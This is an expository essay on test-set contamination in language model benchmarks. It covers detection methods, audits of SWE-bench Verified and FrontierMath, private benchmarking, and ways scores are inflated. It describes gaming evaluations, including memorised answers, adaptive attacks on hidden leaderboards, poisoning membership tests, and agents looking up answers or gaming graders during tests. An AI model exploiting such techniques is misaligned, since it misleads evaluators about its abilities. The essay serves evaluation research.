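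Unlike the likelihood tests, this comparison estimates how many points the leak added, which is what matters for a release decision. But the estimate is right only if the new items are exactly as hard as the old ones. If the new items happen to be 8 points harder, even a model that never saw the old ones will score 8 points lower on them. The classic attempt to rule this out is GSM1k, a set of new problems commissioned to match GSM8K. According to Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, its makers matched the two sets on how often people solved the problems, the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. School arithmetic no longer distinguishes leading models, so GSM1k is now mostly of interest as a template. Few have copied it, so most benchmarks still have no matched set of new problems.

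An easier safeguard is to give both sets to a model that cannot have trained on either, perhaps because it is older than the published test. If its score also drops by about 8 points, the new items are probably just harder.

The comparison can also miss shallow score inflation, such as the kind Spiesberger and colleagues produced with murder mysteries. Their model improved as much on mysteries it had not trained on as on those it had, so testing it on new mysteries in the same style would have shown no gap.

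### Prompting the model to reproduce the test

The most direct evidence of contamination is a model reciting test items. An evaluator can give the model the first half of an item and ask for the rest, or show it the original wording among several altered versions and ask which is the original. Both methods work through an ordinary chat window. If the model continues an item with a long, exact passage that would be hard to predict, it is hard to explain how it did so without having seen the item. Failure is much less informative, because the model may have learned from an item without being able to recite it, refused to answer, or misunderstood the request.

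*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) tries to use such access to detect memorised text without asking the model to recite anything. The model predicts the next token from the beginning of a text, then does so again with extracts from three similar texts in the same dataset placed in front. If the text is unfamiliar, the extracts tend to help because they provide clues about style and vocabulary. If the text is memorised, the model already predicts the right token without the extracts, and adding them tends to interfere with its prediction. For example, the extracts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11 in a patent from the model's training data, but corrected 10 and spoiled 1 in a patent from 2025.

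The extracts change the prediction at only about a tenth of positions, so checking every word would waste most of the queries. The researchers check 16 positions per text, chosen from the words it shares with the extracts. An audit of 100 texts takes at most 3,200 queries (100 texts × 16 positions × 2 queries per position).

On 11 open models, the method separated datasets the models had trained on from newer ones with an average AUC of 0.95, against 0.56 to 0.73 for earlier methods with the same access. It mostly failed on five commercially served models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 nearly always replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, so the researchers call those audits unreliable. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets they had almost certainly seen scored close to material from 2026. MMLU, which has been on the web for years, scored no higher than the new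 material on any of the five. A capable model predicts much of this text correctly whether or not it has trained on it, so the extracts can change few of its predictions. The method also requires users to be able to write the start of the model's reply, a feature some providers have withdrawn from newer models.

### Whether membership inference can prove anything

Suppose a model gives a benchmark's text a higher score than it gives 99% of recent news articles. The benchmark may be easier to predict than news, or its subject may be more common on the web, so this result doesn't mean that the chance of a false accusation is only 1%. To measure the false positive rate, an auditor would have to train the same model many times without the benchmark and count how often the benchmark still scored that high, which no outsider can do. Critics conclude that membership inference cannot prove that a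 company trained on a particular dataset, and Lau and colleagues accept this about their own method.

Published results give the critics considerable support. Many evaluations of these methods took their "seen" texts from before a model's training cut-off and their "unseen" texts from after it. Braun discusses work by Das and colleagues, who showed that a classifier could separate such sets very well from topic and style alone, without consulting the model. He also cites Duan and colleagues, who compared training and test portions of the same collection and found that the methods did barely better than chance. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the seen and unseen texts, AUCs moved by up to 0.42, and none of the methods that work without labelled examples was robust to the mismatch. The 0.95 that Lau and colleagues report may have the same problem, since their unseen texts were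 all newer than the models.

Braun's own attempt to detect contamination failed. He trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations to look for signs of familiarity, and subtracted an estimate of the surface differences between the two sets of texts. One audit then gave a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 when he accounted for the uncertainty in that estimate, and he withdrew the finding. His method also failed to detect contamination in models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose.

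Someone who controls part of the training data can fool these membership tests. *What Really is a Member?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes a way to add text to the training set so that a test gives the wrong answer about a chosen document. Existing tests then did far worse than guessing, even when close paraphrases counted as members. Text written by language models can also mislead the tests, because a model writes by choosing likely words, which makes its output resemble text seen in training. The tests can therefore be less reliable for benchmarks whose items a model wrote.

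Post-training may also make contamination harder to detect. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues showing this effect after modern post-training, and work by Tao and colleagues on a special detector for leaks during reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that in reinforcement learning a model practises on answers it wrote itself, so training need not make the published solution's wording any more likely. Lau and colleagues found that two other kinds of post-training, on example conversations and on human preferences, mostly left their detection signal intact. In one model family AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.86, and elsewhere it stayed level or rose. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding because the checkpoints Lau and colleagues tested had not been through the long reinforcement learning on mathematics and code that current models receive.

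### Markers, spiking and the Poisoned Chalice competition

The objection does not apply when a benchmark's author deliberately introduces randomness. For example, the author could generate 1,000 random strings, pick one at random and include it in the published files. An evaluator could later check to which of the 1,000 a model assigns the highest probability. For a model that never trained on the files, this would be the planted string only one time in a thousand, whatever the benchmark's subject or difficulty. The 999 unused strings provide the comparison that the news articles could not. Shuffling the items before publication answers the objection to the order test in the same way. However, a planted string has the same weaknesses as any canary string, and it must be added before publication, so it cannot help with existing benchmarks.

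Developers can go further because they control the training data. Wei and colleagues propose that developers "spike" this data by inserting some test items a known number of times. They can then use the model's behaviour on those items to judge whether it has memorised others. To do this, they fit a curve that converts a membership score, such as Min-K% Prob, into a probability that the model memorised the item. About ten inserted items were enough to fit the curve, and a curve fitted on one dataset often worked on another.

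With these probabilities the developer can correct an inflated score. Let *cᵢ* be the probability that the model memorised item *i*, *rᵢ* the estimated chance that it would have solved the item without the leak, and *yᵢ* its actual result, 1 or 0. The corrected score is the average over all items of

*cᵢrᵢ* + (1 − *cᵢ*)*yᵢ*

If a model got an item right, with an 80% probability that it had memorised the answer and an estimated 40% chance of success without memorisation, the item counts as 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 of a correct answer in the corrected score. Dropping suspicious items is easier, but if mostly hard items leaked, the remaining items are easier than the full test and the score stays too high.

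The weak point is *rᵢ*, which the researchers estimate with a second language model and which takes much more data to estimate accurately. Their simulations were also easier than real conditions because they removed the random differences between training runs to isolate the effect of the leak. Spiking depends on the developer's honesty, so it can improve a company's own estimates but doesn't let outsiders check them.

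Another response to the critics is to test the detection methods more rigorously. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams had to tell whether a code model had trained on a given file. The organisers used models with public training data and gave the teams full access to them. To remove easy clues, they trained a classifier to separate seen from unseen files by vocabulary and kept only the files it misclassified. They then scored the entries on new files, including files for Mellum, a model the teams had not worked with.

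Two teams submitted methods. The winner, SERSEM, gives more weight to the parts of a file that reflect a programmer's own style, such as comments and long variable names, and also examines the model's internal activations. It reached an AUC of 0.773 on StarCoder2-3B and 0.753 on Mellum. The other entry and the organisers' three baselines, including Min-K% Prob, scored between 0.563 and 0.613.

This is real progress, but keeping only the misclassified files may have left a clue, because reversing the vocabulary classifier's verdicts separates the two sets again. A method that learns from labelled files could have used that clue. In any case, an AUC of 0.77 is far from proof about a single file. The organisers note that being nearly certain about flagged files requires a strict threshold, which misses most of the others that should be flagged.

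### What happens when researchers contaminate a model on purpose

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch, with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set in the training data. The test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They chose MATH because a model has to write out its answers instead of picking from options.

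Scores hardly changed with up to about ten copies, but jumped to nearly the maximum at around 100. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training data (140 million of 6.9 billion tokens), which is a large share. The gain came entirely from reciting memorized answers. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the score fell to practically zero, the same as for a model not trained on MATH.

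A single copy was still detectable in a more sensitive measure, the loss, which is how poorly a model predicts the tokens of a text on average, here the official solutions. The researchers estimated the lowest loss such a clean model could reach with unlimited computation, and nearly all the models trained on at least one copy were below it. This seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that single copies are almost undetectable. The set-up may explain the difference. Schaeffer and colleagues averaged over 5,000 problems and could compare each model with an otherwise identical clean one, and one copy is a much larger share of 7 billion tokens than of 500 billion.

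Later training changed the effect in ways that matter for real models, which go through a lot of it:

- Further pretraining on up to 16 times as much fresh text diluted the leak. It raised the loss on MATH for contaminated models, while clean models kept improving.
- Fine-tuning on MATH's official practice problems helped models with fewer than ten copies and hurt those with more. The contaminated models did get better at unfamiliar problems, but they also forgot the solutions they had memorised, and the forgetting cost them more.

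How much contamination raises a score also depends on the temperature used at test time, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. One wrong word can stop a model from correctly reciting the rest of a memorized solution, and a longer solution has more places for that to happen.

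These numbers can't be carried over to commercial models. Models this small cannot do competition mathematics, so they could only answer from memory, while a capable model can combine a partly remembered solution with its own reasoning. Larger models also need fewer copies of a text to memorise it. The researchers also found that a widely used grading program had been marking only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions as correct, an error larger than most plausible effects of a leak.

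Singh designed his study like a medical trial, with exposure as the treatment. He generated 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four plausible values for a missing piece. An arbitrary private fact determines which value is correct, so a model without that fact can only guess and should get 25%. For each model and type of task, he then trained two add-on modules, one on the facts for half of the tasks and the other on the facts for the remaining half. Every task therefore has one result with exposure and one without, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

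| Model | Task type | Not exposed | Exposed | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database queries | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database queries | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 |

All four effects are clearly larger than chance would explain. Rewording left them almost unchanged (+3.21 to +10.31 points), and a deeper change to the structure of the task reduced them only to between 2.80 and 5.60 points. Schaeffer and colleagues' models, by contrast, lost the whole gain when the wording changed, probably because Singh's models had to remember only one short fact per task and not a whole solution. The deciding fact in a real test item is often short too, such as the name of a function, so rewording an item does not reliably remove the effect of a leak.

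We can infer little about any actual benchmark from the sizes of these effects, because they depend on how strongly the modules act on the model, and Singh ran them at well below full strength. He also designed the tasks so that skill could not help, which means the experiment cannot show how much a leak helps a model that could solve half of the tasks anyway. The experiment does show that exposure alone raises scores, and that the same exposure can have an effect three times as large in one model as in another, so no fixed discount for contamination would be right for both.

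### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The most consequential finding of contamination so far combined several of these methods. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presents the evidence that led the company to drop the bug-fixing benchmark. The investigation began with 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible. One task's hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the correct detail that such a parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software.

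OpenAI then gave GPT-5 each task, along with its official fix and tests, and allowed it 15 turns to draw task details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A second model rated how much each reply revealed, and for the strongest cases another check confirmed that GPT-5's questions had not given the answer away. People reviewed the examples OpenAI published. All three models reproduced material they could hardly have guessed. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from the affected code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the problem and its fix from little more than the task's identification number.

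This shows convincingly that the models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions. The material may have come from the benchmark or from the public software projects it draws on, but the source doesn't affect how to interpret the score. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but it does not estimate how many points the exposure added.

The second half of the audit concerns errors that push scores down. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, those that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers looked at each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

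- In 49, the tests insist on details that a correct solution need not have. One test looks for a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a working solution with any other name fails.
- In 26, the tests check for things the description never asked for. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other 7 had assorted problems.

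The 59.4% is the share of faulty tasks among those that a strong model had trouble with, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower. Still, the 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most 83.6%, and the best published result at the time was 80.9%.

The faults and the leak make each other worse. A model that has never seen the official fix will fail the "get_annotation" task however well it programs, while one that has memorized the name can pass. So near the top of the scale, a higher score may mostly reflect better memory. The faulty tasks also happened to help detect contamination, because solving one is a sign of exposure. This is how OpenAI first became suspicious.

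OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, partly because the same questioning found fewer and milder leaks there and recovered no complete official fix. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's similar audit of the new benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents reviewed the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

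## Who should be allowed to see the questions and the answers?

Outsiders can rarely prove that a model trained on a test, so many evaluators try to prevent such training by keeping the test secret. That works only if the people who hold the questions are careful with them, and some of those people have a stake in the result. Secrecy also makes mistakes in the test harder to find, because fewer people read the questions.

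An evaluation needs items, an answer key and a model, and different parties may hold each of them.

| Arrangement | Who holds the items | Who holds the key | Who runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully public | Everyone | Everyone | Anyone with access to it |
| Hidden key | Everyone | Organiser | Developer, who sends in answers |
| Semi-private | Organiser, but the developer's servers receive them during the test | Organiser | Developer |
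| Shared with a funder | Organiser and funder | Organiser and funder, sometimes except for a holdout | Each model's developer |
| Fully private | Organiser | Organiser | Organiser, using a copy of the model |
| Internal | Developer | Developer | Developer |

A fully public test is the easiest for outsiders to check, but it is also the most likely to leak into training data. Withholding only the answers helps less than it seems to, because a developer can pay experts to answer the published questions. If the test is internal, the public learns only what the developer chooses to report.

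Fully private testing is simple for open models, because evaluators can download the model and run it on a machine that only they control. Companies that sell access to a model normally don't release its parameters, so evaluators have to send the questions to the company.

### ARC Prize's three sets

ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, uses several of these arrangements at once. Its ARC-AGI puzzles test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change and must apply the same change to a new grid. The third version consists of small games without instructions.

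The ARC Prize Foundation publishes some of its tasks for research and practice. It uses a semi-private set to test commercial models through their developers' interfaces. Its Kaggle competition uses a private set that only a few trusted parties can see. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* documentation, contestants' programs must be self-contained, so they can't send the private tasks anywhere. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this set as "theoretically free from leakage".

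During ARC Prize's 2025 competition, contestants saw their scores on the semi-private set, but the private set decided the winners. The rules also required contestants to share their solutions before learning their final scores. This prevented them from adjusting a program until it happened to do well on the tasks that decided the prize.

ARC Prize sets out further rules in its testing policy:

- Providers must agree to zero data retention, meaning that they do not store the tasks or the model's replies.
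- Sponsors, who include AI companies, get no privileged access to the hidden tasks. The foundation discloses its donors, and staff with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it.
- The foundation reports a single run without averaging, and publishes within 30 days of the model's release or, if the model is already public, of the test.
- Models normally get no web search, because a search query could put a task on the web.
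- Companies should not expect repeated rounds of testing to help them improve a model.

The foundation admits that tasks may still leak slowly from the semi-private set, so it plans a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. If the gap narrows, developers may have started to fit their models to the hidden tasks.

This check is weaker than it sounds. The public tasks were easier than the semi-private ones only in ARC-AGI-1. In ARC-AGI-2 the sets are nearly equal in difficulty, and in ARC-AGI-3 the public games are harder. A gap also closes when models solve nearly everything, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

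Chance can also make an honest submission fail. Before it accepts an outside submission on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation requires the public and semi-private scores to be within 3 percentage points of each other. Suppose that each set has 120 tasks and that a system can solve half of all such tasks. The standard error of the difference is then √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/120), or about 6.5 points, so an honest submission would pass only about 36% of the time. Matching the sets for difficulty improves these odds, though probably not enough to make 3 points a sensible limit.

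The foundation doesn't follow all of its own rules either. Its policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports runs that cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. This probably didn't harm the scores, but it shows why a written policy can't replace records of what the testers did.

### A secret test in a familiar format

Even if a private test set stays completely secret, it prevents only one of the five kinds of exposure that Angulo and colleagues list, the leak of the test items themselves. Developers can still train on large numbers of similar questions.

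Developers can train a model for a test's format even when the tasks are hidden, and ARC-AGI-3 may be an example. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it in July 2026, up from the previous record of 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed this model after the format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games without seeing any hidden tasks. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor. It did well on a game with common mechanics but scored below the older model on one that combined rules in an unusual way.

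Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one unusual game proves little, and that the older model had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that the gain on Witness was fairly broad but smaller. Both could be right, because Opus 5 may reason better in general and also have been trained on this type of game. If so, its ARC-AGI-3 score overstates how much better it would do on other unfamiliar tasks.

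### The developer's servers receive the questions

Encryption protects an evaluator's question on its way to a commercial model, but the company's servers must decrypt it so that the model can answer. Safety filters may scan the question, and the servers may store it with the reply. The company does not receive the answer key, but it could have experts or a stronger model work out the answers. It can also recognise an evaluator's traffic from the account that sends it.

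A zero-retention agreement prohibits a company from storing test data. The evaluator cannot inspect its servers, so whether the agreement works depends on the company's honesty and the quality of its engineering. The agreement is still worth having, since most leaks described so far were accidents, and a company can't accidentally train on data it has deleted.

In 2026 this remedy, zero retention, conflicted with a safety measure. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps prompts and replies for at least 30 days, so zero retention is unavailable by default. The policy applied to Claude Fable 5 from June. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the policy exists because some kinds of misuse become visible only across many requests. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to hand over hidden tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an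 article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch.

Anthropic has since offered some eligible customers temporary zero retention, and is introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data on cloud storage they control. The same default applies to Claude Fable 5.2, but ARC Prize published scores for that model in November 2026, so ARC Prize presumably obtained an exemption.

The company that runs the model also controls what answers the questions. Anthropic's filters blocked many science questions before they reached Fable 5, and evaluators could choose to have the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer those instead. The testing company Vals AI measured two scores on GPQA Diamond, and neither shows what Fable 5 itself knows about science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 93.18% with Opus 4.8's answers included and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures.

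### Testing without showing the questions

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) proposes "private benchmarking", in which an evaluator scores a model without revealing the test to the model's owner. The right method for doing this depends on who trusts whom.

If the evaluator and the developer trust the same third party, the evaluator can give it the test and the developer can give it the model. The third party then runs the model on the test and reports the score. This is technically the easiest solution, but a leading model's parameters are extremely valuable, and few developers will want to hand over a copy. Al-Lawati and colleagues object that it also makes independent verification harder, because other researchers have to trust the third party's report.

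Secure hardware reduces the need for trust. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. A test would work as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a program that runs the model on the items and outputs only the score.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a fingerprint of the loaded code with a key built in by its manufacturer.
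3. Each side checks the signature and fingerprint, which show that the agreed program is running on a genuine chip. This step is called attestation.
4. The developer sends the encrypted model and the evaluator the encrypted test. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program publishes the score, and the enclave erases the rest.

Rajore and colleagues found that this added negligible computing time. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on the open model Llama 3.1 in this way. The prototype shows that the method works, but because it used an open model, it doesn't test whether a company would load its most valuable model into such a system.

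Both sides must also trust the chip. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from current enclaves by recording traffic between the processor and memory. A developer that owns the machine has this access. A data centre run by neither party would be safer, but both sides would then have to place some trust in a third party, which the hardware was supposed to make unnecessary.

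Cryptography can remove the need for special chips. In secure multi-party computation, each side splits its secret numbers into random-looking shares, and the two sides compute on the shares. Suppose part of a question is encoded as the number 7, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The evaluator splits 7 into 62 and 45, which add up to 107, and gives one share to each of two computers. To multiply by 3, each computer triples its own share. They get 186 and 135, and keep 86 and 35. These add up to 121, which becomes 21, or 7 × 3. Neither computer can learn the 7 from its own share.

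This example multiplies by a known number. But a developer wants to hide the model's parameters too, and multiplying two secret numbers requires the computers to exchange more masked values. A language model performs billions of multiplications for each token, so these exchanges take up most of the time. Rajore and colleagues call this overhead tractable, but the 2023 system PUMA took about five minutes to generate one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes about three and a half days. Later systems are faster, but this method is still far too slow for long tests of agents built on the largest models.

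### How a hidden test wears out

None of these methods hides the score, which reveals information about the items. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a participant who has never seen them submits 400 random answer sheets. Most score within a few points of 50%. To beat chance, the participant reverses all the answers on each sheet that scored below 50%, then answers each question by majority vote among the 400 sheets.

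After the reversal, each sheet beats chance by about 1.3 percentage points on average. The majority answer across 400 such sheets will be right on about 69% of the questions, even though the organiser revealed only the 400 scores and none of the questions or answers. On new questions, the participant would still get 50%.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack of this kind. It works much better than submitting the best of the 400 random sheets, which would score about 55%, because it uses earlier scores to construct the next submission. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse. With *n* test items, the error from choosing the best of *k* submissions grows roughly with √((log *k*)/*n*) if the submissions are fixed in advance, but can grow with √(*k*/*n*) if they are adaptive. A developer can produce a similar, weaker effect without planning an attack, by keeping the changes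 that raised the score and dropping the others.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose a defence in *The reusable holdout*. The organiser compares a participant's score on an open practice set with the score on the hidden set. If the two are close, the organiser reports only the practice score, which the participant could have computed anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, the organiser reports the hidden score with random noise added, and gives only a limited number of such answers. In a simulation with random labels, an analyst who reused an ordinary hidden set got a classifier that appeared more than 60% accurate. The new method showed the analyst that the classifier was no better than guessing.

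With the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy, a leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Submitting random answer sheets then reveals almost nothing about the hidden answers, and the leaderboard's error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. A leaderboard for language models could apply this rule to repeated versions of one model, but readers would not see the scores of versions that did not clearly improve.

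The worst case may also be rare. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared scores on repeatedly used test sets with scores on final test sets in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But those competitions often had thousands of test items, while many hidden tests for language models have a few dozen or a few hundred, so each score can reveal more about the test.

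### The best of 27 variants

A developer can also inflate a score without learning anything from earlier results, by testing many versions and publishing the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) document this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Chatbot Arena. Visitors to that website type a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. The site let some companies test unreleased models privately and withhold the results, and Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

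Suppose all 27 are equally good and their measurement errors are independent. The expected value of the best score is then about 2.0 standard errors above the true level, with no cheating and no leak. The excess grows slowly with the number of variants:

| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

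If each variant has a true accuracy of 70% and answers its own set of 500 questions, the standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.05 percentage points, so the best variant should score about 74%. If all the variants answer the same 500 questions, the gain is usually smaller because similar models tend to get the same questions right.

On the Arena's scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 that voters prefer the higher-rated model. With 3,000 votes per variant, all against equally good opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 variants gains about 13 points by chance. That is enough to reorder closely ranked models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports that two identical copies of one model received ratings 17 points apart.

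Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Measuring the chosen variant again with fresh votes removes, on average, the part due to chance. The site's operators responded to the criticism by saying that private testing was open to every provider. This answers the complaint about fairness between companies, but a company that tests many variants still gets an inflated score.

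The researchers also object that companies whose models appeared often in comparisons collected more of the site's data, including users' questions, which gave them more material for training their next models. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, more than doubled.

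The temptation to report only the best score exists on ARC-AGI-3 too. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With OpenAI's own system for managing the model's memory, the scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the highest came at the third-highest effort level. ARC Prize published all six scores, so readers can see how little the result depends on the effort level. Companies that test 27 variants could also publish every score.

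### FrontierMath and its funder

The research organisation Epoch AI made FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI paid for it. In early 2025, after contributors and others complained that they had not known about the arrangement, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see all the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement.

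In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the problems. A company has its own reasons to keep such a promise, because a leak would make the test useless to it as well. But even without training on the problems, OpenAI could use them to choose between versions of a model, an advantage its competitors did not have.

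Epoch AI has since added Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, to the original Tiers 1–3. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* quantifies the terms for the private problems and reports the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro.

| | OpenAI had the solution | Score | Epoch held out the solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 problems | 52% | 53 problems | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 28 problems | 25% | 20 problems | 55% |

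In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI also had the questions of the held-out problems. In Tier 4 it had neither questions nor solutions for them.

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. This is weak reassurance for Tiers 1–3, where the 10-point gap has a standard error of 7.5 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about −5 to +25 points. In Tier 4, by contrast, the model did better on the problems OpenAI could not see. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 18% on the problems OpenAI could see and 50% on the held-out ones. The held-out problems in Tier 4 were probably easier. If so, this could mask a moderate benefit from access, and a holdout chosen at random from matched problems would have been more useful.

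Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the problems after the benchmark's revision in June 2026.

### Errors that outsiders could not find

Epoch AI's revision of FrontierMath is the best evidence against secrecy. In May 2026, a notice on the *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%.

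For a year and a half after the benchmark's launch, people quoted its scores as a measure of how well AI could do advanced mathematics. In Tiers 1–3, 128 of the 300 problems were faulty. If no correct solution to any of those could have earned a point, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 57%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% may therefore have been close to the highest possible score, although it looked like failure on half of the problems. The true maximum was probably higher than 57%, because some of the faulty problems must still have given credit for a correct solution.

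According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The old scores were therefore roughly right for comparing models but badly underestimated how much mathematics a model could do.

Mathematicians everywhere could have looked for these errors if the problems had been public. Those who favour private tests reply that publication does not guarantee an error-free test, as the faulty tasks in the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified show. They add that an organiser can correct a wrong answer and rescore the models, but nobody can remove a published question from models that have already trained on it.

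The second point justifies keeping most of a test hidden, but not keeping outsiders away from all of it. Epoch deserves credit for looking for its own mistakes and publishing how many it found, but readers should not have to depend on an organiser's willingness to do that. The secrecy about the funder is harder to defend, since naming OpenAI would not have revealed any of the test problems.

### Showing part of the test

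Outsiders can learn a lot about a test's quality from a small published sample. Epoch AI has made 12 FrontierMath problems public. If 42% of a collection is faulty, 12 problems picked at random will include about five faulty ones, and the chance that all 12 are sound is 0.58¹², or about 0.1%. Outsiders who checked such a sample carefully would almost certainly notice that something was wrong. The sample has to be random because the calculation fails if the organiser publishes its best problems, as people tend to do when choosing examples. The organiser must also leave the published problems out of later scores.

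With delayed release, an organiser gives outsiders the whole test once it is no longer useful. The organiser can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions and answers at the start. When the files are released, anyone can use it to confirm that they have not changed. The check comes too late for decisions already based on the scores, but knowing it will happen gives organisers a reason to be careful. The released test must then be replaced, and Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that constantly changing the questions makes it hard to compare models over time.

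An independent audit could find errors earlier. Rajore and colleagues discuss ways to audit the quality of private benchmarks, which participants cannot check themselves. An academic panel reviews ARC Prize's scoring and security but does not examine every result. A stronger audit would let outside experts solve a random sample of the hidden items and see records of who had access and how many versions each company tested.

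In some subjects, test organisers can do without an answer key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems lists unsolved mathematical questions, so there are no solutions to leak. Epoch does hold programs that check proposed solutions, and anyone who could run them without limit could try guess after guess. Epoch sells access to these programs and promises every buyer the same terms, with no exclusive rights.

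## What if the model can reach the answers during the test?

Keeping a test private stops developers from training on it, but an agent can still use its tools to find the answers during the test. *Glasseek* (2026), a paper about agents that answer hard questions by searching the web, calls this external leakage. It can happen even when the test is new. If an evaluator builds a task from a bug that a software project has just fixed, no existing model has trained on the fix, but an agent with internet access can look it up.

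Unlike an agent that games the grader, an agent that looks up the answer at least submits a correct one. Evaluators need to know which problem they have because the remedies differ.

| | Training contamination | Test-time answer access | Grader gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Before the test | During the test | During the test |
| Can it affect a new item? | Only if the item draws on older material | Yes | Yes |
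| Does the submission solve the task? | Usually | Usually | No |
| What helps most | New or private items | Closing off routes to the answer | A protected grader with better checks |

### Which look-ups spoil a test

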